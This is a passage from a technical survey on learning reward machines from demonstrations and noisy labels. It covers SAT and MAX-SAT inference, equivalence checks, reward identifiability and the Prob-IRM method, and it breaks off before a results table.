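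The learner can pick any history in step 4. If two histories led to the same node but showed different probabilities in the same state, they would be a negative example, and the solver would have separated them. The search in step 2 must end because the true machine satisfies all the constraints. Shehab and colleagues also prove that histories of a certain finite length are always enough, although much shorter ones worked in their experiments.

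### Recovering the reward values

The solver finds the machine's structure but not its outputs. Step 5 is an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problem on the product process, and Shehab and colleagues solve it with a linear-algebra method that they had published in 2024. The formula for the optimal policy shows why linear algebra is enough. With λ = 1, taking logarithms gives

log π(a | s, u) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [δᵣ(u, L(s′)) + γV(s′, u′)] − V(s, u),

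where the sum runs over next states s′ and u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)). The learner now knows everything in this equation except the outputs δᵣ and the values V, and both appear linearly.

For the patrol, at most 48 of the 64 pairs of cell and node can occur. For example, no cell in room A goes with u₀, because the room's label has already moved the machine to another node. With four actions, this gives 192 equations in 64 unknowns: 48 values and 16 outputs. The equations still don't fix the outputs completely, because adding the same constant to every output changes all the values by the same amount and leaves the policy unchanged.

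### Results with known policies

Shehab and colleagues first tested the method on policies that they computed exactly, with γ = 0.9. To list every machine that fits, they added a constraint excluding each solution they found and ran the solver again.

| Task | States | Longest history | Negative examples | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, non-stuttering | 16 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 s |
| Patrol, without that constraint | 16 | 6 | 168,341 | 6.97 s |
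| Patrol with a hallway, non-stuttering | 9 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 s |
| Block stacking, non-stuttering | 60 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 s |

For the patrol, the solver found six solutions. All six are the true machine with its three non-initial nodes renamed, which can be done in six ways. The non-stuttering constraint reduced the number of negative examples by a factor of 23. This saved only modest time inside the solver, and most of the gain came from writing fewer constraints into the formula.

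In the second task, a hallway separates the rooms on a 3-by-3 grid. The hallway's label H keeps the machine at its current node, but it lengthens the shortest history that leads to u₃ from A, B, C to A, H, B, H, C, so the learner needed to look at longer histories to recover the same machine. The amount of data needed to learn a machine therefore depends on the environment as well as on the machine.

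In block stacking, a robot moves three coloured blocks between three piles. There are 60 possible arrangements, and each of the nine actions specifies which pile to take a block from and which pile to put it on. Three arrangements are labelled a, b and c, and the rest share the label I. The robot earns a reward of 1 for building a, b and c in that order. The solver found two solutions with three nodes, again the true machine and a copy with its nodes renamed. In a variant where the robot also had to avoid one arrangement, many more machines fitted the behaviour.

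These tests show that the encoding works when the learner has exact probabilities for every history up to the chosen length, but no one has these probabilities for a real demonstrator.

### Working from recorded runs

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), the journal version of the paper, extends the method to a finite set of demonstrations. The learner counts how often each action follows each pair of state and label history, and uses the frequencies as estimates of π_PTP. It can't test these estimates for equality, because two estimates of the same probabilities will almost always differ slightly, and the learner would then treat nearly every pair of histories as a negative example.

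The remedy is a bound on how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. Measure the distance between two sets of action probabilities by adding up the absolute differences over all actions (the L1 distance). After n visits to a pair of state and history, the probability that the estimate is at least ε away from the true probabilities is at most

(2^|A| − 2) · exp(−nε²/2),

where |A| is the number of actions. Each of the two estimates under comparison has its own radius ε, which shrinks as the number of visits grows. Choose the radii so that the bound is α/2 for each estimate. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, both estimates lie within their radii of the truth. If the estimates are further apart than the sum of the two radii, the learner records a negative example. When the true probabilities are equal, it makes this mistake with probability at most α. The bound does not limit the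 opposite mistake, in which the learner overlooks a real difference.

Distinguishing two histories can take hundreds of visits. Suppose there are 4 actions, α = 0.001, and the agent's estimated probabilities are (0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15) after one history and (0.25, 0.45, 0.15, 0.15) after another. The gap is 0.4, so each radius can be at most 0.2. Setting 14 · exp(−n × 0.2²/2) = 0.0005 gives n = 50 ln 28,000, or about 512 visits to each of the two pairs of state and history.

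That requirement applies to an observed gap of 0.4. If the true gap is 0.4, the observed gap may be smaller, so detecting it with the same confidence requires radii of 0.1 and about 2,048 visits to each pair. The largest possible gap is 2, which occurs when the agent never takes the same action after both histories, and detecting it still requires 21 visits to each pair.

The error rate α also applies to each comparison separately. If the learner makes 100,000 comparisons between histories that lead to the same node, α = 0.001 allows up to 100 false negative examples on average. A single false example can force an extra node into the machine or leave the solver with no solution.

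Shehab and colleagues therefore replace SAT with weighted MAX-SAT. The constraints that make the machine well-formed stay compulsory, while each negative example becomes optional and has a weight. The solver looks for the machine that satisfies all the compulsory constraints and the greatest total weight of negative examples, so it can discard a few examples that conflict with the rest. However, a one-node machine now satisfies all the compulsory constraints, so the rule of stopping at the first n that works would always stop at one node. The user has to decide how many nodes to allow instead.

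### Results with recorded runs

For block stacking, Shehab and colleagues simulated demonstrations of 20 steps each and counted the machines that fit, with α = 0.05:

| Demonstrations | Negative examples | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 | 24 |
| 3,000 | 226 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 304 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 456 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,965 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,242 | 2 |

Five thousand runs leave only the true machine and one other, each with a renamed copy. The two machines differ in a single transition. Suppose the robot has built a and b, so c comes next, but it then rebuilds a. In the true machine c still comes next, but in the other the robot has to build b again. The runs can distinguish the machines only if the robot returns to a at this point, and a robot on its way to c seldom does. The second cup of coffee caused the same problem when the rewards were visible. Identifying this one transition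 in a three-node machine took a million runs, or 20 million recorded actions.

The second experiment used a simulated robot arm with two joints that had to move through three target poses. The researchers divided the arm's state space of two angles and two angular velocities into about 17.4 million cells. Each action was one of 25 combinations of torques. The expert was a neural network trained for 20 million steps with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. To keep the expert's behaviour consistent within each cell, they always sampled its action at the cell's centre.

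From a million trajectories, plain SAT found no solution, while weighted MAX-SAT found two, up to renaming. Some false negative examples were probably unavoidable at this scale. With 25 actions, an observed gap of 0.4 at α = 0.001 requires about 1,250 visits to each pair instead of 512. If every trajectory lasted the full 160-step episode, the recordings would contain about nine actions per cell on average, although an expert's runs are concentrated in far fewer cells.

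The third experiment used other researchers' recordings of thirsty mice exploring a maze with 127 positions and a single water port. Shehab and colleagues took 200 trajectories of 22 steps each, set α to 0.001 and allowed two nodes. Only one machine fitted. Its two nodes match two phases that biologists had already described. The mice first head for the water and, once they have drunk, explore the maze or go home.

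The structure is plausible, but the recovered rewards explain the behaviour poorly. The trajectories contain only 4,400 actions, so the mice never visited most combinations of position and node, and about 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero. The reward step takes logarithms, which are undefined at zero, so the researchers raised every probability below 0.05 to 0.05. The policy that follows from the recovered rewards is at a distance of 2.66 from the mice's estimated policy, only slightly closer than a policy that picks every action at random, which is at 2.97. Allowing a third node didn't help, and one of the resulting machines had a distance of 2.71. The experiment supports the claim that the mice behave differently before and after drinking, but it is weak evidence about what they find rewarding.

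### Scoring whole machines

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) scores complete machines, including their outputs, by how probable they make the whole set of demonstrations, so it doesn't need to estimate a separate set of probabilities for each history. For each candidate machine, the learner solves the product process, uses the label history to find the node u at each step, and assumes that the expert picks action a with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, u, a)). It then multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded actions and combines the result with a prior that favours transitions that give no reward or leave the node unchanged.

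There are far too many machines to try them all, so the search changes a few transitions at random and decides whether to keep the new candidate. It always keeps a better one and sometimes keeps a worse one, less often as the search goes on. This technique, simulated annealing, makes it possible to escape from a machine that no small change improves. Topper and colleagues ran the search three times for each task and kept the machine with the highest score. They then trained an agent on the inferred reward and measured how much of the true reward it earned per episode:

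| Task | Nodes | Demonstrations | Expert's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge, avoiding lava and drying off if wet | 3 | 1,000 × 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee, avoiding decorations | 3 | 100 × 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Deliver weak coffee (worth 1) or strong coffee (worth 2) | 4 | 300 × 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner can beat the expert because the simulated expert makes random mistakes, whereas the learner optimises the inferred reward fully.

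These demonstrations contain between 10,000 and 30,000 actions, compared with the 20 million needed to identify the block-stacking machine. This is partly because Topper and colleagues set β to 50, which makes an action whose Q is lower by 0.1 about 150 times less likely. For the block-stacking demonstrator, with λ = 1, such an action is only about 10% less likely, so each recorded action gives much less information. The stacking experiment also used a stricter test, because a machine with one wrong transition on a rare detour would count as a failure there but could still earn full reward in the table above.

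Earlier methods for learning tasks from experts needed more help or allowed fewer hypotheses. Topper and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Memarian and colleagues that uses L* with a teacher, who says which label sequences achieve the goal and so supplies reward information in another form. A 2017 method by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used behaviour alone, but it learned only all-or-nothing tasks and had to compare every pair of candidates in advance. This was practical for the 930 candidates in the original work, but Topper and colleagues had millions, which would have required trillions of comparisons.

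Topper and colleagues proposed a method for learning reward machines from behaviour without observing rewards or nodes a year before Shehab and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had solved this problem. The earlier method requires the exact number of nodes and the set of possible reward values, and it comes with no guarantee that the demonstrations identify the machine. Shehab and colleagues' SAT method needs only an upper bound on the number of nodes and has such a guarantee, but only when the exact action probabilities are known. With only recorded runs, it returns a list of machines that fit them, which may include some that more data would rule out.

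## When are two reward machines equivalent, and how is that checked?

When a solver returns several reward machines, the task may still be clear, because they may all describe the same task. Two machines can be equivalent in the sense that they give the same rewards, or in the weaker sense that they lead to the same behaviour even if their rewards differ. An observer who sees no rewards can only establish that the behaviour matches.

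### Same rewards or same behaviour

Two reward machines are input-output equivalent if they give the same sequence of rewards for every sequence of labels. An algorithm can check this by starting both machines at their initial nodes, feeding them the same labels and recording each pair of nodes (u, v) they reach together. The machines are equivalent exactly when, at every such pair, they output the same reward for every label. Each pair needs only one visit, so comparing two four-node machines takes at most 16 visits.

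This test can be too strict because some label sequences never occur in a given environment. Xu and colleagues therefore compare machines only on attainable sequences, those that the environment can produce. In their simulated car task, one typical run of JIRP ended with a machine that differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every attainable sequence.

When the rewards are hidden, Shehab and colleagues use policy-equivalence instead. Two machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy. For every attainable history σ, every state s in which it can end and every action a, this means

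π₁(a | s, u) = π₂(a | s, v),

where u and v are the nodes that the two machines reach after σ.

Input-output equivalence implies policy-equivalence. If two machines give the same rewards after every history, they define the same optimisation problem, and with the entropy bonus that problem has only one solution.

The reverse is false. Take the patrol machine with γ = 0.9 and change some of its outputs:

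| Node | Label | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | A | 0 | 0.9 |
| u₁ | A, C or D | 0 | −0.1 |
| u₁ | B | 0 | −1 |
| u₃ | D | 1 | 1 |

All other outputs stay at 0. The new rewards and penalties always cancel out, because the 0.9 for reaching A equals the discounted sum of the penalties that follow, however long the agent takes to get to B. The agent therefore behaves exactly as before, even though someone reading the altered machine might conclude that the agent likes room A and dislikes room B.

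The alteration is an example of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. The method assigns an arbitrary number Φ(u) to each node and adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for moving from u to u′. Every Q(s, u, a) and V(s, u) then falls by Φ(u). The policy depends only on Q − V, so it doesn't change. In the table, Φ(u₁) is 1 and the other potentials are 0.

Whether two reward machines are policy-equivalent depends on the environment. The two reward machines for the coffee task that differ only in what happens after a second cup are policy-equivalent in an office where the agent can reach the coffee machine only once, because no history contains a second cup. They are not policy-equivalent in an office where the agent can get refills, because one of them makes the agent avoid the coffee machine on its way to deliver the first cup and the other doesn't.

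### A check for two known machines

The definition leads directly to a test. It runs the two machines in step through the environment and keeps track of triples (s, u, v), made up of the current state and a node of each machine:

1. Solve both product processes to get the policies π₁(a | s, u) and π₂(a | s, v).
2. For each possible starting state, let both machines read its label. This gives the first triples.
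3. At each new triple, compare the two sets of action probabilities. If they differ, stop, because the machines are not policy-equivalent.
4. If they agree, follow every possible move to a next state s′, let both machines read its label, and add the resulting triples to the list.
5. If there are no new triples left, the machines are policy-equivalent.

The test is correct because every attainable history leads to one of these triples, and the two sets of probabilities at that triple are the two machines' predictions after that history. There are infinitely many histories but at most |S| · |U₁| · |U₂| triples, which is 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 for two four-node machines on the patrol grid. Comparing the patrol machine with a copy of itself requires checking only 48 triples, one for each attainable pair of cell and node, because both machines are always at the same node.

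If the search takes the earliest triples first, it also finds a shortest history that separates the machines. Suppose a faulty patrol machine goes back to u₂ when the agent slips from room C into room B, so the agent has to visit C again. The history A, B, C, B then leads to u₃ in the true machine and to u₂ in the faulty one. From the same cell of room B, the true machine sends the agent towards D and the faulty one sends it towards C.

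This procedure follows from the definition, but Shehab and colleagues did not use it. In their 2026 work on raw trajectories, they suggest an equivalence test for candidate machines as future research.

The closest published method is PEC, an algorithm from Murjani and Patel's *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026). It checks whether data collected under a fixed policy can ever distinguish two models of an environment with memory. PEC runs both models in step and looks for a reachable pair of nodes at which they predict different observations after an action that the policy sometimes takes. The search is much the same as in the test above, except that PEC compares predicted observations instead of an optimal agent's actions.

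PEC agreed with a brute-force comparison of histories on all 3,700 pairs of models that Murjani and Patel tried. Its running time is proportional to the number of node pairs, and it took 4.65 seconds to certify that two models with about a million node pairs were indistinguishable. A search over triples should therefore be practical for machines small enough for people to read. Solving the two product processes may well take longer than the search.

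Murjani and Patel also show why visiting every node is not enough to tell two models apart. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze sees a cue and can then either wait or run. One model records the cue and the other doesn't, but their predictions differ only if the agent runs. An agent that always waits visits every node of the first model but produces no evidence favoring either model.

Computed policies are approximate, so the comparison in step 3 needs a tolerance. Murjani and Patel derive one for their own comparison, and the same reasoning works here. Suppose every computed probability is within η of its true value, and the smallest nonzero difference between true probabilities is g. Then the computed values differ by at most 2η when the true probabilities are equal, and by at least g − 2η when they are not. Any tolerance between 2η and g − 2η gives the right answer, and one exists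 if η is less than g/4.

### How long the histories must be

A learner has its own candidate machine but, in place of the true machine, only the demonstrator's behaviour after histories up to some length, or depth. A candidate might fit all of this behaviour and still fail on a longer history. Shehab and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the depth exceeds |S| · u_max², where u_max is an upper bound on the number of nodes in each machine.

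The proof runs the true machine and the candidate in step. Suppose the candidate fits every negative example up to that depth but violates a longer one. Then there are two histories, σ and σ′, that end in the same state s and take the candidate to the same node v, although the demonstrator acts differently after each.

1. Follow the run behind σ and write down the triple (state, true node, candidate node) at each step. There are at most |S| · u_max² different triples, so a longer run must repeat one.
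2. Cut out everything between the two occurrences of the repeated triple. What remains is still a possible run, because the state is the same on both sides of the cut. Both machines also carry on as before, because their nodes are the same.
3. Repeat this until no triple occurs twice. The shortened history has at most |S| · u_max² labels and ends at the same triple as σ.
4. Do the same to σ′.
5. The demonstrator's behaviour depends only on the state and the true node, so it still acts differently after the two shortened histories. They form a negative example within the original depth.
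6. The candidate still ends at v after both, so it violates an example that it was supposed to fit. This is a contradiction.

The cuts have to be made in the sequence of states. Two cells with the same label may have different neighbours, so cutting between matching labels could leave a run that is impossible in the environment.

The argument covers nodes and transitions but not outputs, and one number per node and label can't always make the recovered policy optimal. For example, an environment might have two identical corridors, each with one end labelled p and the other labelled q, and no way to get between them. The entrance cells have different labels, and the true machine uses them to reward p in one corridor and q in the other. No cell belongs to both corridors, so there are no negative examples and a one-node machine fits. But that machine gives each label the same reward in both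 corridors, so it can't make p the optimal destination in one and q in the other. The problem disappears if outputs may also depend on the state and action, a more general form that Shehab and colleagues say their procedure can handle.

For the patrol task the bound is 16 × 4² = 256, but a depth of 6 was enough. The bound covers the worst case, where a run passes through every triple before any difference shows. In the patrol, three labels (A, B, C) lead to the furthest node, and one or two more are enough to test any transition from there.

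The solver's six solutions at that depth are all renamings of the true machine. They are input-output equivalent once they have the same outputs, so the learner can stop. Shehab and colleagues note that a learner may stop at any depth where all remaining solutions are policy-equivalent.

The cutting argument also lowers the bound that Xu and colleagues gave on the episode length needed to learn from visible rewards. When the true machine and a wrong hypothesis run in step, a shortest run on which their rewards differ never repeats a triple of environment state, true-machine node and hypothesis node, because cutting out the repetition would leave a shorter run with the same final disagreement. A minimal hypothesis has no more nodes than the true machine, so |S| · |U|² steps per episode are enough. For the patrol, the bound falls from 655,359 steps to 256.

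### Two endings that look the same

In the block-stacking variant stack-avoid, the robot has to build arrangement 1 and then arrangement 2 without passing through a forbidden arrangement, F. The true reward machine has four nodes. Node u₀ is the start, and u₁ means the robot has built arrangement 1. Success leads to u₂, where the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Passing through F gives a one-time reward of 0.2 and leads to u₃, where the robot receives no further reward.

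At both u₂ and u₃, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so the entropy bonus makes it choose each of its nine actions with probability 1/9. An observer therefore sees the same random behaviour after the label sequence 1, I, 2 (success) as after 1, I, F, 2 (failure), where I labels all other arrangements.

With exact policies and histories of up to eight labels, Shehab and colleagues' solver found a three-node machine, unique up to renaming. This machine uses one node for both success and having passed through F. When they allowed four nodes, the solver found more than 1,000 solutions.

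Shehab and colleagues conclude that recovering the four-node machine would require longer histories. Longer histories might rule out some of the 1,000 solutions, but they can't single out the true one, because a machine in which success led to u₃ and the forbidden arrangement to u₂ would produce the same predicted behaviour after histories of any length. A learner that waits until all candidates are renamings of each other would therefore never stop here, though it could stop if it tested them for policy-equivalence.

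The outputs of the three-node machine describe the task better than its nodes, which alone could easily make the forbidden arrangement look like a second way to complete it. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10 at the start. The three-node machine therefore leads to the same behaviour if it gives a reward of 10 for completing arrangement 2, 0.2 for passing through F, and nothing afterwards. Potential shaping can't remove the difference of 9.8 between these two rewards, because both transitions lead from u₁ to the same node and shaping changes their rewards by the same amount.

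A learned machine's outputs also depend more on good data than its other parts do. With data as sparse as the mouse recordings, relying on the outputs to distinguish success from failure would be unwise.

Recorded runs leave a more serious ambiguity in stack-avoid. After 1,000 demonstrations of 20 steps each, two machines remained, each with a renamed copy, and a million demonstrations left the same number of solutions. One machine is the three-node one described above. In the other, passing through F after building arrangement 1 has no effect, and the robot carries on towards arrangement 2.

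To rule out the second machine, the observer would have to see the robot build arrangement 1, pass through F, return to arrangement 1 and act at random there. But after F the robot wanders among 60 arrangements and rarely returns to arrangement 1 before the run ends. Confirming that the robot treats F as forbidden requires knowing this transition, and a million demonstrations were not enough to determine it.

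### What behaviour leaves open about rewards

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces it to Ng and Russell, who noted that behaviour can't reveal an agent's exact reward function. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal without an entropy bonus.

With the entropy bonus, the remaining freedom has an exact description. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability and any function v of the state. They prove that exactly one reward has π as its optimal policy and v as its value function:

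r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′. The observer can work out π from behaviour but learns nothing about v, so there is one free number for each state. Any two rewards that fit the same policy differ by potential shaping, averaged over next states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to economists, Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of people's choices over time. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, where the reward is also free wherever the expert has zero probability of going.

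A reward machine leaves less freedom than an unrestricted reward, which for the patrol would have 48 free numbers, one for each pair of cell and node in the product process. The machine has only 16 outputs, and most of the rewards in Cao and colleagues' formula can't be expressed with them. Shaping by node always can, because the label determines the next node. This leaves at least four free numbers, one potential for each node. Adding the same constant to every output is the special case where all the potentials are equal.

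Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study rewards that depend on the next state, as a reward machine's outputs do. They find two further kinds of freedom:

- **Redistribution:** the reward can move between possible next states as long as the expected reward for each state and action stays the same. If pressing a button produces tea or coffee with equal probability, and nothing later depends on which, then paying 1 for coffee, 1 for tea or 0.5 for either leads to the same behaviour.
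- **Unreachable transitions:** the reward for a step that can never occur could be anything.

The ambiguity increases if the reward can also change over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that depend on the time step, where v can be any function at each step. It gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm for finding the reward that changes least often. Choosing that reward is similar to choosing the machine with the fewest nodes. Both rules select a simple explanation, but the agent's real reward may be more complex, as in stack-avoid, where the true machine has more nodes than the simplest one.

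### Using a learned machine in another environment

Whether these ambiguities matter depends on how the machine will be used. Skalse and colleagues treat an ambiguity as harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. A policy-equivalent machine is good enough to reproduce the agent's behaviour in the original environment. To predict the agent's behaviour in a new environment, the learned machine and the true one must also be policy-equivalent there.

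Ng and colleagues' result holds for every environment, so shaping by node is safe even when the environment changes. The altered patrol machine, with its odd rewards for A and B, would still produce the right behaviour on a different grid, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

Redistribution can cause serious errors. If a new drinks machine has separate buttons for tea and coffee, the three rewards that were indistinguishable before now lead to three different policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that an unrestricted reward that fits the original data perfectly can have any expected value wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones. A reward machine's errors are more constrained, because it must give the same output wherever the node and label are the same. But if a node and label never occurred together in the original environment, the output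 and transition for that pair are still guesses.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same agent in two environments, or under two discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant if the two are different enough. This means that they don't allow matching changes of value that would cancel out in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also considers three environments.

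This theorem assumes that r(s, a) is the same in both environments, which may not hold for a reward machine. The machine gives reward based on the next label, so the expected reward for an action changes when the action's likely results change. As a result, shaping by node remains undetectable in any number of environments with the same discount factor. Two different discount factors can reveal it, because shaping rewards that cancel at γ = 0.9 don't cancel at γ = 0.5.

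The three-node machine for stack-avoid works better in new environments than one might expect from its merged node. Shaping the true machine with a potential of 10 at the success node makes it give a reward of 10 on success, 0.2 for passing through F, and nothing afterwards. The two final nodes then give the same rewards forever, so merging them changes nothing. With the right outputs, the three-node machine is therefore policy-equivalent to the true one in every environment that has the same labels and discount factor.

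The equivalence fails if the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 2, but the learned machine still gives 10. Ignoring the entropy bonus, suppose the robot can pass through F now or succeed four steps later. Under the true machine, success is worth 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125, so the robot passes through F for a reward of 0.2. Under the learned machine, success is worth 10 × 0.5⁴ = 0.625, so the robot waits.

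The merged node also makes the machine harder to extend. If a designer adds a third arrangement for the robot to build after a success, the three-node machine will start that stage after a failure too.

The other machine that fitted a million demonstrations is riskier to reuse. It lets the robot continue after passing through F, so it can discourage this only with a one-off penalty. A penalty that keeps the robot away from F in the original environment may be too small in a new environment where the detour around F is much longer.

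## What if the high-level events are unknown or misread?

So far, the learner has been given the correct label of every state. In practice, someone has to write the labelling function, and on a robot it usually depends on detectors that make mistakes. A single mistake can leave a learner that requires an exact fit with no answer. Suppose an agent fetches coffee and delivers it, but the coffee detector doesn't fire, so the trace is o 1 instead of c 0, o 1. Another agent goes straight to the office and produces the trace o 0. No reward machine fits both traces. A misread label also does more damage than a noisy reward, because it can put the machine at the wrong node for the rest of the run.

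### Learning the labels from behaviour

The 2026 method of Shehab and colleagues needs no labelling function. The learner works from raw states such as grid cells, so the history policy replaces the prefix tree policy:

π_h(a | s, τ) = π(a | s, δᵤ*(u_I, L(τ))),

where τ is the sequence of raw states so far, including s, and L(τ) is the matching sequence of labels. The observer has the left side and must work out both L and δᵤ on the right.

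The lemma about negative examples holds for raw trajectories as well as label histories. But the solver can now account for a difference in behaviour by changing either the machine's transitions or the labels of the cells along the trajectory.

The formula therefore needs a second group of variables alongside the transition variables b(i, k, j) and their matrices B(k). The new variable ℓ(k, s) is true if state s has label k. For the patrol, this makes 64 + 64 = 128 variables. Each state then gets its own transition matrix,

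M(s) = (B(1) ∧ ℓ(1, s)) ∨ (B(2) ∧ ℓ(2, s)) ∨ …,

which equals B(k) for whichever label k the state has. Multiplying these matrices along a trajectory gives the node where it ends, just as multiplying the B(k) did when the labels were known. The solver must give each state exactly one label and send the two trajectories of every negative example to different nodes.

Anchoring, a further constraint, gives the first state label 1. The four labels are interchangeable, so without anchoring the solver would find 24 versions of every solution that differ only in label numbering, and with it the solver finds 6. There are also 6 ways to name the three non-initial nodes, so the patrol should have 36 solutions that all describe the same task.

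The user sets upper limits on the numbers of nodes and labels. The limit on labels affects readability. If that limit is five, the solver can split room A into two labels with identical transitions, and no behaviour could show that both labels refer to the same room. The earlier theorem on the required history length still holds, with the same bound.

Shehab and colleagues tested the method on two 4-by-4 grids, using exact action probabilities after trajectories of up to nine states. In a warehouse task, a robot had to go back and forth between a pickup cell and a drop-off cell while avoiding four dangerous cells. The solver found 12 solutions, all renamings of the true one. In the patrol task, it found the expected 36 solutions and also recovered the rooms when they had irregular shapes like Tetris pieces.

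A person can colour the learned labels on a map and recognise the rooms, but each label only groups cells that have the same effect on the task. In the warehouse, all cells other than the pickup, drop-off and danger cells share one label, whatever they contain. The person also has to work out which colour means "pickup" and which means "danger".

Learning the labels takes far more data. For the patrol, 7,264 negative examples were enough when the labels were known, but when they were unknown, the nine-state trajectories produced 414 million negative examples, which took up 24.76 GB. Most of these were redundant, since Shehab and colleagues still got the right answer when they gave the solver only 5,000 random examples for each final cell, or about one in 5,000 overall.

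### Choosing which trajectories to ask about

The number of trajectories in the patrol grows almost fourfold with each extra step, so Shehab and colleagues also developed an active version that asks only about selected ones:

1. Solve the problem with short trajectories. This leaves many candidates, each with its own machine and labels.
2. Take a random sample of the candidates.
3. Search for pairs of trajectories, one step longer than before, that end in the same cell and that at least one candidate sends to the same node.
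4. Score each pair by how evenly it splits the sample. If 90 candidates send the pair to the same node and 110 send it to different nodes, the score is 90.
5. Ask how the demonstrator acts after each trajectory in the 250 pairs with the highest scores. If its action probabilities differ, add the pair as a negative example.
6. Solve again, and repeat with longer trajectories until all remaining candidates are renamings of each other.

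A pair of trajectories that splits the candidates evenly can eliminate half of them if the demonstrator acts differently after the two, but eliminates none if it acts the same after both.

The paper justifies this selectivity by claiming that a longer trajectory can't eliminate any candidate if the extra steps leave the true machine at the same node. This is too strong. In the patrol, slipping from C back into B leaves the true machine at u₃, but that history can eliminate a faulty candidate that returns to u₂. The error doesn't affect the algorithm, because it chooses pairs by how the candidates disagree.

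For the patrol, the active version started from trajectories of up to six states, which left 1,152 candidates:

| | All trajectories | Active version |
|---|---|---|
| Longest trajectory | 9 states | 13 states |
| Trajectories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Mean total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

The active version used about 1/37 as many trajectories. It started with 6,895 and then queried at most 250 pairs at each of seven lengths, which added up to 3,500 more. The time saving is smaller because the first solve alone took 2,350 seconds.

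By the time trajectories were 13 states long, 96.6% of 30 trials had reached the 36 correct solutions with a sample of 200 candidates, and 83.3% had with a sample of 100. Choosing pairs at random still left 378 candidates on average. In the warehouse, the active version started from more than 150,000 candidates and, with a sample of 100, succeeded in all 15 trials by a trajectory length of 12. Random choice had made no useful progress by length 20.

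Answering each query requires the exact action probabilities after a specific sequence of cells. An observer of a real demonstrator would have to estimate them. An observed gap of 0.4 required 512 visits per history earlier. At that rate, 3,500 trajectories would need about 1.8 million visits, and the observer would have to get the demonstrator to follow each sequence hundreds of times. Shehab and colleagues call the method a foundational step, not a complete practical solution.

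### Learning from unreliable sensors

In other settings the events have names but the sensors that detect them are unreliable. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this case called Prob-IRM, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* presents a much extended version. The agent learns by acting rather than from demonstrations, and it can always observe whether an episode has succeeded, has failed or is unfinished.

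The first step is to turn each sensor reading into a probability. Take an office grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines, and a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time both when there is coffee and when there isn't. If the sensor fires, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent has really found coffee:

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

The sensor is very accurate, but coffee is so rare that a third of its detections are false alarms.

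Prob-IRM then draws ten possible traces from each recorded run. At each step it includes each event with its estimated probability, so coffee with a probability of 0.65 appears in about six or seven of the ten. It drops steps without events, merges repeats, and adds the beginnings of finished traces as examples of unfinished ones.

To find a machine, Prob-IRM uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a short set of logical rules that explains a set of examples. Here the rules describe the machine's transitions. Each example carries a penalty for leaving it unexplained, and the program minimises

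length of the rules + total penalty of the unexplained examples.

Discarding a trace that appears often in the samples carries a larger penalty, so the search can ignore a rare misreading but not a common pattern. Successes, failures and unfinished runs have equal total weight, because otherwise the many early failures would dominate, and the first machine in the coffee task would only record that the agent must avoid decorations. As with weighted MAX-SAT, the user has to limit the number of nodes in advance (to ten in the experiments), because the search can discard examples instead of adding nodes.

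When the agent acts, it can't be sure which node the machine is at, so it keeps a belief, a probability for each node. After each step, the new belief is

βₜ₊₁(u′) = Σ βₜ(u) · P(ℓ),

where the sum runs over all nodes u and labels ℓ with δᵤ(u, ℓ) = u′, and P(ℓ) is the probability of label ℓ given the readings. When the coffee sensor fires for the first time, the belief in "carrying coffee" rises from almost 0 to 0.65. The policy takes the whole belief as an input along with the state.

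Prob-IRM learns a new reward machine when its beliefs match the known outcomes of episodes too poorly. The threshold corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 55% for the actual outcomes across episodes. Prob-IRM keeps the old machine unless the new one scores better.

The update has a known flaw. If the agent stays in the same cell for two more steps and gets the same reading each time, the belief rises to 0.88 and then 0.96, although the agent has learned nothing new. The paper reports that this made little difference in its experiments.

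### Results with noisy labels

The experiments compared both versions of Prob-IRM with agents that had a correct hand-written reward machine but the same noisy sensors. The levels in the table are the probabilities that a noisy sensor's reading is correct. Only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the coffee-and-mail task, where two sensors were noisy.

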